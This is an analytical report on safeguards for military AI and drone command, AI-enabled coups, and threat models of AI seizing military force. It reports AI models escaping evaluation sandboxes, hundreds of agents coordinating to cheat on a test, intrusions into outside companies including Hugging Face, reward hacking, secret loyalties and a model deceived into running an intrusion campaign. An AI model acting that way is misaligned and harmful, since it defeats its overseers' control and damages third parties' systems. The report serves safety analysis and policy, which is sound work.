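*Integrity of command* means that the force acts only on genuine orders. It requires cryptographic authentication, as nuclear launch orders do, and well-protected computers and communication links. A drone then has to ignore even a genuine order if it can't verify it, perhaps because of jamming. Managing codes for hundreds of thousands of cheap drones, many of which crash in enemy territory, is also much more work than for a few thousand warheads. Authentication cannot stop a faulty lead system from misusing its own drones, because the orders it sends them are genuine.

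*Containment* limits how much of the force any one node can reach and avoids a weakness common to every part, for example by using five unrelated models. This reduces performance. Suppose the best model hits the target with 60% of its drones and the next best with 50% (both figures are invented). If the best model controls all 1,000 drones, the army gets 600 hits, but if each model controls half, it gets 550. The army loses one hit in twelve, but if either model has a flaw, half the force still works. The army also has to maintain two sets of software, and separate swarms may be harder to combine for a large attack.

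*Soundness of command* means checking whether an order should be carried out, even when it is genuine. One method is to require more than one party to commit the force. Another is to let nodes lower in the chain of command refuse an order on narrow grounds such as illegality. Both methods can delay or block a proper order. A second approver may be out of reach when an attack begins, and software that judges legality will sometimes block a lawful strike. It will also sometimes allow an unlawful strike that comes with a clever justification.

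A design from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, comes close to letting machines refuse. It leaves irreversible strikes to people, and the AI agent also hands other decisions back to them when there is less reason to trust its inputs or when the proposed action doesn't match its own assessment. This could stop an attack based on bad data, but it wouldn't stop a coup if the person who got the decision back was staging it.

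| Source of the danger | Integrity of command | Containment | Soundness of command |
|---|---|---|---|
| An enemy who breaks in | Makes entry harder | Limits the number of drones within reach | Helps if the enemy can't imitate every approver |
| A faulty or misaligned lead system | Keeps it from commanding other systems' drones | Limits the damage if the models differ | Helps if the check doesn't rely on the same model |
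| The legitimate commander | No effect | Little effect, because he commands all the lead systems | The main protection |

Torges expects commanders to welcome integrity and containment, which protect their control from everyone else. Soundness takes away some of that control, and the commander usually has to agree to it first.

The same nuclear history that supports Shanahan's point about incentives also weakens his claim to have found a model for soundness. He lists the core requirements of American nuclear command as assured, timely, secure, survivable and enduring. A president needs nobody's agreement to order a launch, and a reckless order could meet all five requirements. In China, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, has the authority to launch. In these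 two countries at least, the strongest checks apply to people below the leader.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also describes the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which fits the same pattern. A requirement for a human in the loop restricts the people who give the orders, and those people objected to it.

Commanders may be less keen on containment than Torges suggests. It leads to missed targets and duplicated software every day, but they would see its benefit only when a model fails. A common system such as Maven is useful, and a general who has never seen it fail badly has little reason to ask for a second one.

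Commanders do, however, have a selfish reason to accept one safeguard. LawAI, a legal research institute, calls the American president's sole authority a "single point of potential failure" because the president could be assassinated. Letting any two of three officials commit the force, as in the earlier arithmetic with launch officers, would protect against both the loss of one official and misuse by one. A leader might accept this arrangement if he feared assassination more than disagreement.

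### Why drones are harder to lock up than warheads

The nuclear comparison is weakest on how often the weapons are used. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, whereas American forces carried out 13,000 strikes against Iran in 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). The paper also cites Project Maven's statement that the project has since accelerated targeting to 5,000 targets in a single day.

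Suppose a safeguard wrongly blocks one proper order in a hundred, and each strike needs one order. It would have stopped three or four strikes on every day of the Iran campaign, and would stop 50 a day at the faster pace. The same safeguard on nuclear weapons would have blocked nothing for eighty years, because nobody ordered a nuclear strike in that time. A nuclear force can therefore tolerate a cumbersome procedure that a drone brigade would try to get rid of within a week. This makes the "always" half of the requirement much stronger for drones.

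The enemy's speed adds to the pressure. In an October 2025 interview with the podcast host Rodriguez, the defence analyst Paul Scharre warned of "flash wars" that could spiral out of control like a stock market crash, with no way for people to stop them. Requiring a second person's approval is most useful in such a war, but that is also when it is most likely to look like a fatal delay.

The "never" half is less strict for a single drone than for a nuclear weapon. A drone that attacks the wrong lorry may kill several people, while a nuclear weapon could kill hundreds of thousands. But an army can learn little about the risk of 1,000 drones going wrong together from an error rate that is tolerable for one. If all the drones run the same model, the risk is closer to that of a nuclear weapon, but the army is still following rules written for single weapons.

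One option is to require more approvals for larger orders. An ordinary strike could go ahead under ordinary rules, while an order that redirected several hundred drones would need several people's approval. Forethought's coup study similarly suggests requiring more approvers for larger changes in strategic objectives. Large orders are rarer, so requiring extra approval only for them would cause fewer delays. The rule would have to count related orders together, because a large attack can consist of many small orders.

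Daily use also has an advantage, since it exposes faults that nuclear planners could never observe. If a particular fault hasn't appeared in 13,000 independent strikes, we can be 95% confident that it occurs less than about once in 4,300 strikes under similar conditions. But those strikes wouldn't expose a fault that appears only when somebody orders the system to surround a parliament.

### Military AI loyal to one person

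Forethought's coup study, published in April 2025, focuses on that last case. It assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and cyber offence, well beyond the systems that existed at the time. It calls such AI plausible within five to ten years and argues for preparing early.

Coup leaders today need soldiers. In established democracies they rarely get them, because soldiers remain loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Forethought worries that a head of state could get machines with no such loyalty. In one of its scenarios, a country facing a dangerous rival buys robots to replace soldiers, and the head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. In the rush, developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. The robots later sometimes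 break the law by obeying him, although nobody necessarily planned a coup when they wrote the rules.

The scenario is believable because requiring the system to obey the commander-in-chief is almost always reasonable. The requirement becomes dangerous only when he gives an illegal order, and designers may put off deciding how the system should handle one because the question is politically awkward.

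A *secret loyalty* is harder to notice. The system appears to serve the army but works for someone else. The study considers an executive at the company that built it the most likely candidate. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them. The study describes this deception as basic and easy to discover in 2025, and says that inserting a loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed would have been very difficult. It predicts that this will become easier once AI does most of the work of developing AI. An executive could then tell one generation of models to pass the loyalty on to the next, long before an army tested the weapons.

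The experiments show that a model can have a hidden goal, but not that an executive could keep one hidden through several generations of models while competitors, auditors and military testers looked for it. The study's argument depends on one company being so far ahead that nobody else can check its work. If several companies were at a similar level, their models could monitor each other.

A usurper may not need to control most of the armed forces. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept everyone else from intervening. In the 1,000-drone army, one lead system with 200 drones might be enough to take a lightly defended capital, even if each of the five systems ran a different model. The limit on how many weapons one system commands may therefore need to be lower to prevent a coup than to contain a software fault.

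The study also describes a coup that needs no automated weapons. In this scenario, most officers rely on the same AI adviser. The plotters take control of it and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has effectively succeeded. Officers who would have resisted give up because they think they are alone. Torges's argument is about removing people from the chain, but here they stay in it and lose their independence because they rely on the same source of advice.

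### Splitting command, suppliers and switches

Most of Forethought's remedies make command of a large force depend on several people again. Control over military AI could stay with many lower-level officers, each in charge of a small group of weapons, so that a general could command a large force only through human subordinates. If twenty officers each commanded 50 drones, a usurper who needed 200 would have to win over four of them. Alternatively, a large group of drones could act together but need several people to approve its orders, possibly with a court able to veto unlawful ones. This keeps more of the advantage of coordination, but it relies on a few approvers at the top instead of many officers who might refuse. Forethought's later list of policy ideas includes a cap on the autonomous force that any one person may command.

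Having several manufacturers is also necessary but not sufficient. If five companies build the drones but all use one developer's AI to design them, the same flaw or secret loyalty could end up in all five products. The coup study therefore recommends that manufacturers use AI from several independent developers. It also recommends audits with access to a model's internal workings and training data, and storing a digital fingerprint of the finished model in several places so that people can detect later tampering.

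Another proposal is a remote off-switch that people control and that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement. This would help against a misaligned system, but whoever holds the switch can disarm the force. A usurper could turn off the drones defending the government, and an enemy who gained access could win a battle without firing. Giving each part of the force its own switch would reduce that danger but make it slower to stop everything.

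The proposal closest to the human refusals in South Korea is to train the weapons to obey the law. The study goes further and suggests considering a ban on autonomous weapons firing at a country's own citizens. Both rules are hard to write. In a constitutional crisis, two authorities may each claim to be the lawful one, and a drone may have too little information to judge between them. The study considers having AI follow a committee's likely judgement, but notes that complete deference would let the committee stage the coup itself. Its firmest recommendation is to test the rules on a very large number of unusual cases before deploying the weapons.

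Forethought concedes that some of its proposed rules could slow the adoption of military AI, and that protecting democracy is of little use if the democracy then loses to a foreign rival. It favours the rules that reduce military capability the least. It also wants Congress to write limits on autonomous weapons into law, since the Pentagon could rescind its own directive at any time.

The coup study argues that powerful people might agree to such limits while none of them knows who will be in a position to seize power. A future president's opponents have reason to fear an obedient drone force under his command, and he would have as much reason to fear it if he lost an election and they took control of it. This argument works best before the force exists, because once someone commands it, he knows the limits would restrict his own power.

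## Unauthorised access to weapons and critical equipment

An AI system, or a person using one, might also operate a weapon through unauthorised access rather than delegated control. Reports of such intrusions often say that hackers "took control", which can mean any of four things that vary widely in difficulty.

| What the intruder does | What it means | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches a network | Gets into the owner's computers | Many cases, some of them by AI models in 2026 |
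| Disrupts equipment | Makes it stop or work badly | Civilian power and industrial equipment |
| Commands equipment | Makes it do what the intruder chooses | A power grid, for a few hours, and weapons under development, in tests |
| Keeps command | Goes on commanding it after the owner notices and responds | No public case with a weapon |

Disrupting a weapon can itself amount to direct control, as when software keeps an air defence battery from firing. But an intruder who wanted to use the battery would have to command it, and to keep using it they would have to stay in command while its owner tried to take it back.

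In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The US Justice Department later identified them as Russian military intelligence officers. They briefly controlled the equipment, because they chose what to switch off, but they lost control when staff restored the power by hand within hours. In 2017, an attack that the US Treasury attributed to a Russian state research institute only disrupted its target, a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The plant's safety equipment shut it down automatically, as it was designed to do when something went wrong.

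### What the auditors found

The best public evidence about weapons comes from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reviewed tests of major weapons that the Pentagon was developing. Testers playing the enemy used fairly simple tools to take control of systems, and mostly went unnoticed. Officials in charge of the weapons nevertheless told GAO that their systems were secure, and dismissed some of the test results as unrealistic.

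They may have had a point, since testers sometimes start with knowledge that an enemy would have to steal. But an enemy may have years to prepare, while testers have a limited time. GAO thought the Pentagon probably knew of only a fraction of the vulnerabilities, because it had not tested every programme and the tests did not cover every kind of threat.

These tests are evidence that outsiders can command a weapon's computers, but not necessarily that they can fire the weapon. The details are classified, and GAO's public findings are too general to show how many of the tests could have had a physical effect. The weapons were also unfinished, and one purpose of the tests was to find faults in time to fix them.

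GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) found that the Pentagon was testing more but often failed to ask its suppliers for secure weapons. Three of five programmes that GAO examined had signed contracts with no cybersecurity requirements, although the Pentagon's own guidance warns, "if it is not in the contract, do not expect to get it". GAO recommended that the Army, Navy and Marine Corps tell their programmes how to write such requirements. The Army did so in 2022. In May 2026 the Navy said that it expected to finish its instructions, which will also cover the Marine Corps, by the end of fiscal year 2028.

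GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that fewer major programmes had carried out cybersecurity assessments before the recommended deadlines than a year earlier. Among programmes on a faster track meant to produce prototypes within five years, four of 19 had met the recommended timing or planned to, compared with three of 12 the year before. These samples are too small to show a trend, but the share was low in both years. Several programmes plan to test later than recommended, which leaves less time and money to fix any problems. GAO judged all the programmes against 2020 guidance, which the Pentagon has since replaced.

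GAO also asked about *zero trust*, the principle that a network should verify every person, device and program that asks for access, even if the request comes from inside. This makes reaching a network much less useful to an intruder. Most weapon programmes had no strategy for zero trust. The Pentagon plans for all its IT organisations to adopt it by 2027, but has only promised separate guidance for weapons.

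There are also fewer people to do this work. In GAO's 2026 survey, 37 of 48 programmes had lost staff. In May 2025, the defense secretary ordered cuts at the office that oversees operational testing of weapons. Officials there told GAO they worried that the armed services might use the faster track to avoid some tests.

Eight years of audits suggest that the Pentagon has taken the problem more seriously since 2018 but still checks many weapons late. Outsiders cannot tell how secure the finished weapons are.

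### How quickly AI has learned to hack

GAO's first review used human testers, but the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how much of such work AI models can do alone. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a leading model could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, AISI had put the doubling time at eight months. The revision raises the implied growth from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold a year, and two models released that spring exceeded even the faster trend.

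AISI also builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks for models to attack. In the spring of 2026, its ranges were small company networks, and the models started with access to them. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed one range in six of ten attempts. The ranges had no active defenders and no penalties for setting off alarms, so success was weak evidence that a model could attack a well-guarded target.

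A harder test followed in December. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. They succeeded in every completed run, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally limit what the public can do with them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

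The simulated network belonged to a company doing sensitive commercial research, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The result is therefore strong evidence that AI can get into a reasonably defended office network by itself. It did not test whether AI can command a weapon, which may run on unusual software, accept only authenticated orders and have a crew beside it.

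People can also use these abilities. In an article for the Modern War Institute, the researcher Burak Oktenli describes a campaign disclosed in November 2025, in which a state-linked group persuaded an AI model that it was doing authorised defensive work. The model then carried out most of an intrusion against about thirty organisations, with people intervening at only a few points. Safeguards that an AI company runs on its own servers may catch such misuse, but they do little once people can download a similarly capable model. Downloadable models trailed the best models by six to ten months in AISI's 2025 tests and by less in later ones, though AISI does not assume that they will match the best models' latest jumps in ability as quickly.

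### Models that went outside their limits

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into the systems of real companies that nobody had told them to attack. OpenAI had been testing how well several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, could hack, and had made them less likely to refuse. OpenAI (2026) reported that the models escaped a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI's security team had also noticed unusual activity.

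OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models entered the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with the contractor that ran the tests.

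Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That is rare, but at that rate a million similar runs would produce more than 40 such cases. The rate doesn't apply to ordinary use, because these models ran without their usual safeguards and Anthropic had asked them to break into something. Four of the six runs came from the same exercise.

The three models involved behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real but continued. Claude Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model stopped once it had evidence that its target was real. Anthropic finds this somewhat encouraging but warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

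The earliest of these intrusions happened in April. When Anthropic contacted the organisations in late July, the two it could reach had not noticed anything. An intruder doesn't have to defend its access against an owner who is unaware of it, so these cases don't show whether an intruder could keep command. The Hugging Face case is slightly more informative, because there the owner noticed and the models lost their access.

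AISI also had an incident, in a test where it had deliberately given AI agents internet access. In a few runs, the agents went outside the task and took sustained action against real people. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported further, milder cases on real websites, some of them run by American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the effects to be minimal.

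None of these published accounts describes a model commanding a weapon. The models reached ordinary computers and websites, usually while trying to score well on a test. Anthropic saw no evidence in its July cases of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and OpenAI described its models as "hyperfocused" on the test. This offers some reassurance to people worried about AI seeking power, but a model pursuing a trivial goal can still damage the systems it enters.

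Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that could be passed by cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems to get a better score. Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the same simulations. If training on such tasks contributes to this behaviour, better tasks would prevent some of these incidents. However, Anthropic was studying its own products and does not claim that cheating is the only cause.

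### Equipment that is guarded, crewed and offline

*Physical separation* means keeping equipment off the internet, behind guards and in the hands of a crew, so that an intruder has no easy way to reach it. For example, breaking into a company's network does not help an intruder reach a howitzer that has no network connection. If the howitzer behaves strangely, its crew can cut the power or stop loading it. Nuclear weapons also have coded locks.

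*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) gives another reason to be less alarmed about weapons. A weapon that escapes control still needs fuel, ammunition and maintenance, which limits the damage it can do. The paper compares a single rogue weapon to an industrial accident. The comparison fails if the supply unit believes its orders are genuine and keeps delivering ammunition.

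Dubber and Lazar are much more worried about software that states might build to attack electricity, fuel and water supplies. Such software could copy itself and would never need refuelling. They expect governments to deploy it as soon as possible, perhaps before testing it fully, because the ability to threaten another country's infrastructure is useful. Civilian equipment also tends to have fewer guards than a missile battery.

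The main objection to relying on physical separation is that armed forces keep connecting their weapons to networks. GAO reported in 2018 that the Pentagon's weapons were more networked and more dependent on software than ever, which made them more capable but also more vulnerable. Drone swarms and shared air pictures cannot work without connections. Isolation can also cause accidents. The Iranian crew that shot down a Ukrainian airliner in 2020 had no working link to superiors who might have corrected them.

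General-purpose AI is also starting to be connected to physical equipment. Anthropic has announced a research preview of a "Model Hardware Standard" for a first group of laboratories and manufacturers. It is a common specification meant to let AI agents operate physical devices safely. Here people deliberately delegate control to AI, and no weapons are involved. But a shared standard would make it more common for language models to run machines, and how well the standard limits what the models can do would then matter a great deal.

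Even a weapon that is never connected to the internet runs software written elsewhere. If an AI wrote that software, a mistake or a hidden function could be in the weapon before anyone starts guarding it. There is no publicly known case of this in a weapon. Careful review can find faults whether a person or an AI made them, but it takes skilled people, and the Pentagon has been losing them.

Owners can also be wrong about whether a system is isolated. Anthropic and its contractor both thought that the test environment had no internet connection, and it took them months to find out that it did. Some weapon programmes told GAO that they had no zero trust strategy because their system had no network connectivity. That is reasonable while the system stays isolated, but weapons remain in service for decades and receive many upgrades that could connect them, so somebody has to check the isolation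 regularly.

### Prevention and emergency response

AI companies and testers have published the most detailed changes, because the incidents happened to them. Anthropic admits it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It now wants evaluators to confirm that the environment is sealed before each test and to tell the model explicitly what it may not touch. A separate monitor should watch the run and end it if the model exceeds its limits. Evaluators should also make sure the task is possible, because an agent that cannot solve a problem as intended will often look for another way.

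AISI paused its riskiest tests after its own incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) says that AISI tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them, and that it could resume most of the paused tests by October.

The National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations that might be attacked to expose less equipment to the internet and install security updates within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Reducing exposure suits weapons well, but updating them within hours suits them badly, because a hasty change to a missile's software could make it fail or fire wrongly. The Pentagon's major programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, so the security of weapons depends heavily on the contract and on early testing.

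In his Modern War Institute article, Oktenli urges armed forces to use a separate check to decide what an AI may do, ideally in hardware that the AI cannot alter. An enemy who misled the AI would then still lack permission to fire. The system would wait for authorisation before a serious action and abort if none came. The check would also have to cover whole sequences of actions, because steps that seem harmless individually can add up to an attack. As with nuclear locks, an enemy who blocked the authorisation would also stop the weapon from being used.

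*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, studied how to respond if prevention fails and people can no longer adequately constrain a general-purpose AI that acts by itself. It found that governments and companies had no common way of recognising such a case and no agreed threshold for treating it as an emergency. Detection relied mostly on developers testing and monitoring their own models, which may behave differently in use than in tests.

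The incidents disclosed the following summer show why a threshold is hard to set. Models had entered other organisations' systems without permission, but they were looking for test answers and did limited harm. A low threshold would have governments responding to every misconfigured test, while a high one might delay their response until an AI held so many computers or other resources that containment no longer worked. RAND specifically warns about this danger.

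RAND recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition and on warning signs, and that governments consider making developers report incidents. It also recommends protection for employees who raise concerns, closer cooperation between countries, and containment measures that people can use quickly. Developers should write down who alerts whom and practise the procedure regularly. If the AI were connected to weapons, those exercises would have to include the weapons' crews, who may be the only people close enough to disconnect it.

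## The argument that AI could seize military force, premise by premise

Some researchers fear that AI could use military force to take power from governments, a larger disaster than a swarm of drones attacking the wrong people. One of them is Ajeya Cotra, whom the podcast host Patel (2026) introduces in *Ajeya Cotra* as a researcher on loss-of-control risks at METR, an organisation that tests AI models.

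Her version of the argument, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), begins with an AI company handing more and more work to AI agents, until a "rogue swarm" of them controls its operations and the development of later models. By then, she writes, governments and armed forces may depend completely on these systems, which would let the swarm seize "hard power". Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, quotes the passage to dispute it. He says such stories are common and cites a post on the forum LessWrong, *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over*, as a summary of them.

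For an AI to seize power with weapons that armed forces already own, five things would have to be true:

1. Some AI would seek this kind of power.
2. Armed forces will hand over enough control points.
3. The AI could use those control points together.
4. People could not take them back in time.
5. The AI could keep itself running afterwards.

### Why an AI might seek power

The usual reason for expecting AI to seek power is the *instrumental convergence thesis*. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so AI systems with very different goals would all have some reason to acquire them. But an AI that tries to take over and fails may lose whatever it already has. According to *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, classic versions of the argument rely heavily on the assumption that the AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. Without that assumption, the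 AI has to weigh what it could gain from a takeover against what it could lose, and it may do better by not attempting one.

The models in the 2026 incidents also showed little sign of ambition and were mostly trying to get better test scores. But the scale of the Hugging Face attack surprised Cotra, who helped investigate it for METR and Redwood Research. She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately. Instead, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and formed large teams to cheat, and 700 of them worked together against Hugging Face. This is a small-scale example of what the instrumental convergence thesis predicts, because the agents had a trivial goal and breaking into another company's systems was useful for reaching it.

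That is still a long way from seizing an army, which would be of no use to an agent pursuing a test score. The first premise requires an AI with a goal that would justify so much risk, and probably a willingness to wait years for its chance, but nobody has observed such an AI.

The motive could also come from a person. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* sets aside why AI would attack and addresses only whether it could win if something pointed it towards that goal. Someone trying to seize power with an obedient AI would easily satisfy the first premise, though the problem would then be a coup rather than a rogue AI.

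### How much armed forces will hand over

Steckler's main objection is that the US military is too big and too slow to become an easy target. It has over two million troops and about 750 bases abroad. People operate most of its equipment, and it is generally guarded and not connected to the internet. As a company commander, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He writes that a swarm of AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. An AI could take over such a force only after the military had replaced much of it with technology that does not yet exist.

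He expects any replacement to take a long time. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the Pentagon used eight-inch floppy disks in nuclear command until 2019. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Steckler (2026) sorted the obstacles into eight kinds, using autonomous drones as his example. He also considered which obstacles would remain in a total war against an equal opponent such as China.

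| Barrier | Example from the study | Effect of a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-recognition models that fit on small devices do about 30% worse than laboratory versions | More money and talent help, but the hardest problems may remain |
| Culture | The Army spent about a decade pairing attack helicopters with a drone that did not suit them | Resistance continues at first, then gives way |
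| Bureaucracy | A programme meant to deliver thousands of drones by August 2025 delivered hundreds | Procedures speed up |
| Politics | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old drone | Among the first barriers to fall |
| Industry | American drone makers depend on China for batteries and rare earths | Output rises, but missing components stay missing |
| Testing | An uncrewed helicopter flew in 2013 but was not cleared for operations until 2019 | Testing speeds up, but commanders still insist on a minimum of safety |
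| Integration | In 2024 a warship captain put off an AI software update because he was unsure about using it in combat | Still highly complex, however urgent the need |
| Oversight | Pilots waited between five minutes and an hour for permission to attack | Some approvals speed up, but people probably keep the authority |

Steckler wants the Pentagon to remove many of these barriers because he worries that the United States will adopt AI too slowly. His study is not about takeover, and since he also wrote the sceptical post, the two are not independent evidence. But the study draws on interviews with Pentagon officials, Ukrainian forces and drone makers, and its examples are specific.

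The usual reply is that competition between states would push militaries to hand control to AI. Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026) predicts that after 2030 AI will entirely control at least the decisive early engagements of a war, and that any armed force that keeps humans in or on the loop will lose. The "flash wars" that Scharre described to Rodriguez would put generals under the same pressure. An essay in the US Army War College's War Room (2024) warns against confusing "we should not do it" with "we cannot do it".

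Software has also spread much faster than Steckler's cavalry comparison suggests. An official quoted in his study said that computer vision raised the number of targets American staff could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. The increase required no new aircraft. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) contrasts AI with earlier technologies such as laser-guided bombs and networked command at sea, which spent years in trials or minor roles before they became central. Hardware can be fielded quickly too. A small American company won a contract for a cheap attack drone in the summer of 2025, and the drone was flying in combat less than a year later.

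But the claim that forces with human supervision will lose is a forecast, and Ukraine, the country under the most pressure to automate, has not acted as if it were true. It trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and was still recruiting. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the Pentagon has removed many of its own barriers to AI over the past 18 months, but adoption could stay confined to a handful of offices.

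Governments may come to depend on AI without arming it. *Could a company overpower nations*, an essay that Cotra links to at this point in her argument, compares this dependence to that of police who need cars to catch criminals in cars. If AI finds flaws in software faster than people can repair them, developers will need AI to repair them. This kind of dependence seems very likely, but a government that lets AI maintain its computers gives it access to those computers, not necessarily to a launcher.

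Much also depends on how much of the force is "enough". Two million troops are a strong objection if the AI needs most of them, but a weaker one if it needs only a small part of the force and the rest stand aside, as in many human coups.

Steckler trusts commanders not to use equipment that puts their own troops at unacceptable risk. That should keep out AI that often fails, but not a misaligned system that performs well until it has a reason not to. Detecting such a system would take skilled testers, and the Pentagon's testing office lost nearly 74% of its staff and 80% of its budget in the cuts of May 2025.

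### Using many weapons at once

An AI with access to many weapons would still have to make them work together, which their owners often can't do. The Army's helicopters and drones struggled to work together, although the manufacturer had designed the drone to do so. In 2024, the manager of an Army AI project described the data it needed as "spread out all over the place" and unlabelled. Today's drone swarms still have at least one pilot. In Ukraine, where companies are working hard on swarms, the head of one company said in January 2026 that the state of swarming was "overstated".

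This protection is a by-product of poor organisation, which armed forces are spending money to fix. Steckler himself recommends investing in infrastructure to manage large numbers of autonomous systems together. Whoever controlled that infrastructure could use it to direct those systems, which is why Torges worries about command becoming concentrated at a single point.

The Hugging Face attack is better evidence for coordination than for any other part of the argument, because hundreds of agents organised themselves even though their test was meant to keep them apart. But they did so on ordinary computers, and the narrow software on most drones could not join such a team. An AI would have to direct the drones through a command system that reached all of them. The number of weapons an AI could use together therefore depends mainly on how armed forces build their command systems, and less on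 how well AI agents cooperate.

### Taking control back

Slow change gives people time to notice trouble. Steckler expects that overcoming the physical obstacles would take long enough for the world to become much more alert to AI risks. An essay in Noema also predicts several natural checkpoints at which researchers could reduce the danger before a superintelligence could "go rogue". Events so far mostly support these predictions. Hugging Face shut the intruders out, and American officers called off the boarding of the Chinese ship.

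Cotra, who is less confident about future warnings, calls the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot and says it might be the last. If she is right, people would have years to learn but few failures to learn from. A capable AI with military ambitions would have good reason to behave well until an attempt to seize force was likely to succeed.

People might also choose not to switch the AI off even if they could. If a government relied on AI to defend its networks and direct its air defences during a war, it would lose those defences by switching the AI off, and its generals might rather keep using a system they distrusted than accept certain defeat.

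Preparation could shorten the delay. Somani and colleagues found no agreed threshold for declaring an emergency, so officials could spend the first hours arguing about whether they were in one. RAND has also run exercises around a "robot insurgency", and *Infinite Potential*, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, describes them.

People should be able to regain control of a single weapon fairly easily, because its crew can stop supplying it. Regaining control of a system that a whole armed force relied on would be much harder, even if the off-switch worked perfectly.

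### Running without people

An AI that killed or drove away the people who keep its data centres and weapons running would need robots to replace them, and robots with such general skills are not in wide use. Data centres need electricity, spare parts and repairs. Uncrewed weapons also need maintenance. An executive at a company that builds uncrewed ships asked Steckler what happens when a seagull flies into the air intake. On an ordinary ship, the crew would clean up and make repairs. In Ukraine, the catapults that launch larger drones break after about twenty launches.

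An AI that wanted control could leave people alive and have them do the work, just as conquerors have usually kept power stations staffed. The fifth premise is therefore much easier to satisfy for an AI that wants to rule people than for one that wants to kill them all.

But an AI that ruled people would depend on them to maintain its weapons. Engineers could stop work or damage the equipment, so the AI would need a lasting way to threaten or persuade them. Keeping control of the weapons for years would be far harder than using them once.

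### What RAND's extinction study found

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, is often cited as evidence against takeover. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. His team of three started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, pathogens and climate change.

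The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study's three routes to nuclear use:

- A government deliberately brings AI into nuclear decisions.
- AI deceives the people who make those decisions, either with misleading messages or with false technical data.
- AI gains unauthorised control, at some future time when nuclear safeguards are weak.

The study also lists four capabilities an AI would need to cause extinction, whatever method it used. It would have to have extinction as its objective, be able to work through the computers that run key physical systems, survive without human maintainers, and persuade or deceive people while avoiding detection. Vermeer's team concluded that the attempt would fail if the AI lacked any of these. They also thought somebody could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps by accident.

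On nuclear weapons, the team "could find no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction". Vermeer explains that even if an AI could launch all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, some people would probably survive, because humans are too numerous and too widely scattered. The finding is based on how many people the weapons could kill, so it is little evidence about whether AI could get hold of them.

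*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (Existential Risk Observatory, 2025) makes a similar complaint. It says the study treats two of the three nuclear routes, deception and unauthorised control, as serious risks, and calls them non-existential only because a nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. It also argues that an AI could take control without killing many people, and gives the example of the Netherlands in 1940, where nine million people surrendered after German bombers killed 1,150 in Rotterdam, about one death for every 8,000 people in the country.

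The Observatory is right that humans could lose control more easily than they could be driven extinct, and RAND's study did not try to assess loss of control. But the Dutch example makes the attacker's task look easier than it was. A German army had already invaded and was fighting its way across the country when the bombs fell, and it stayed to enforce the surrender. An AI would need something that could do what that army did.

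### How the odds multiply

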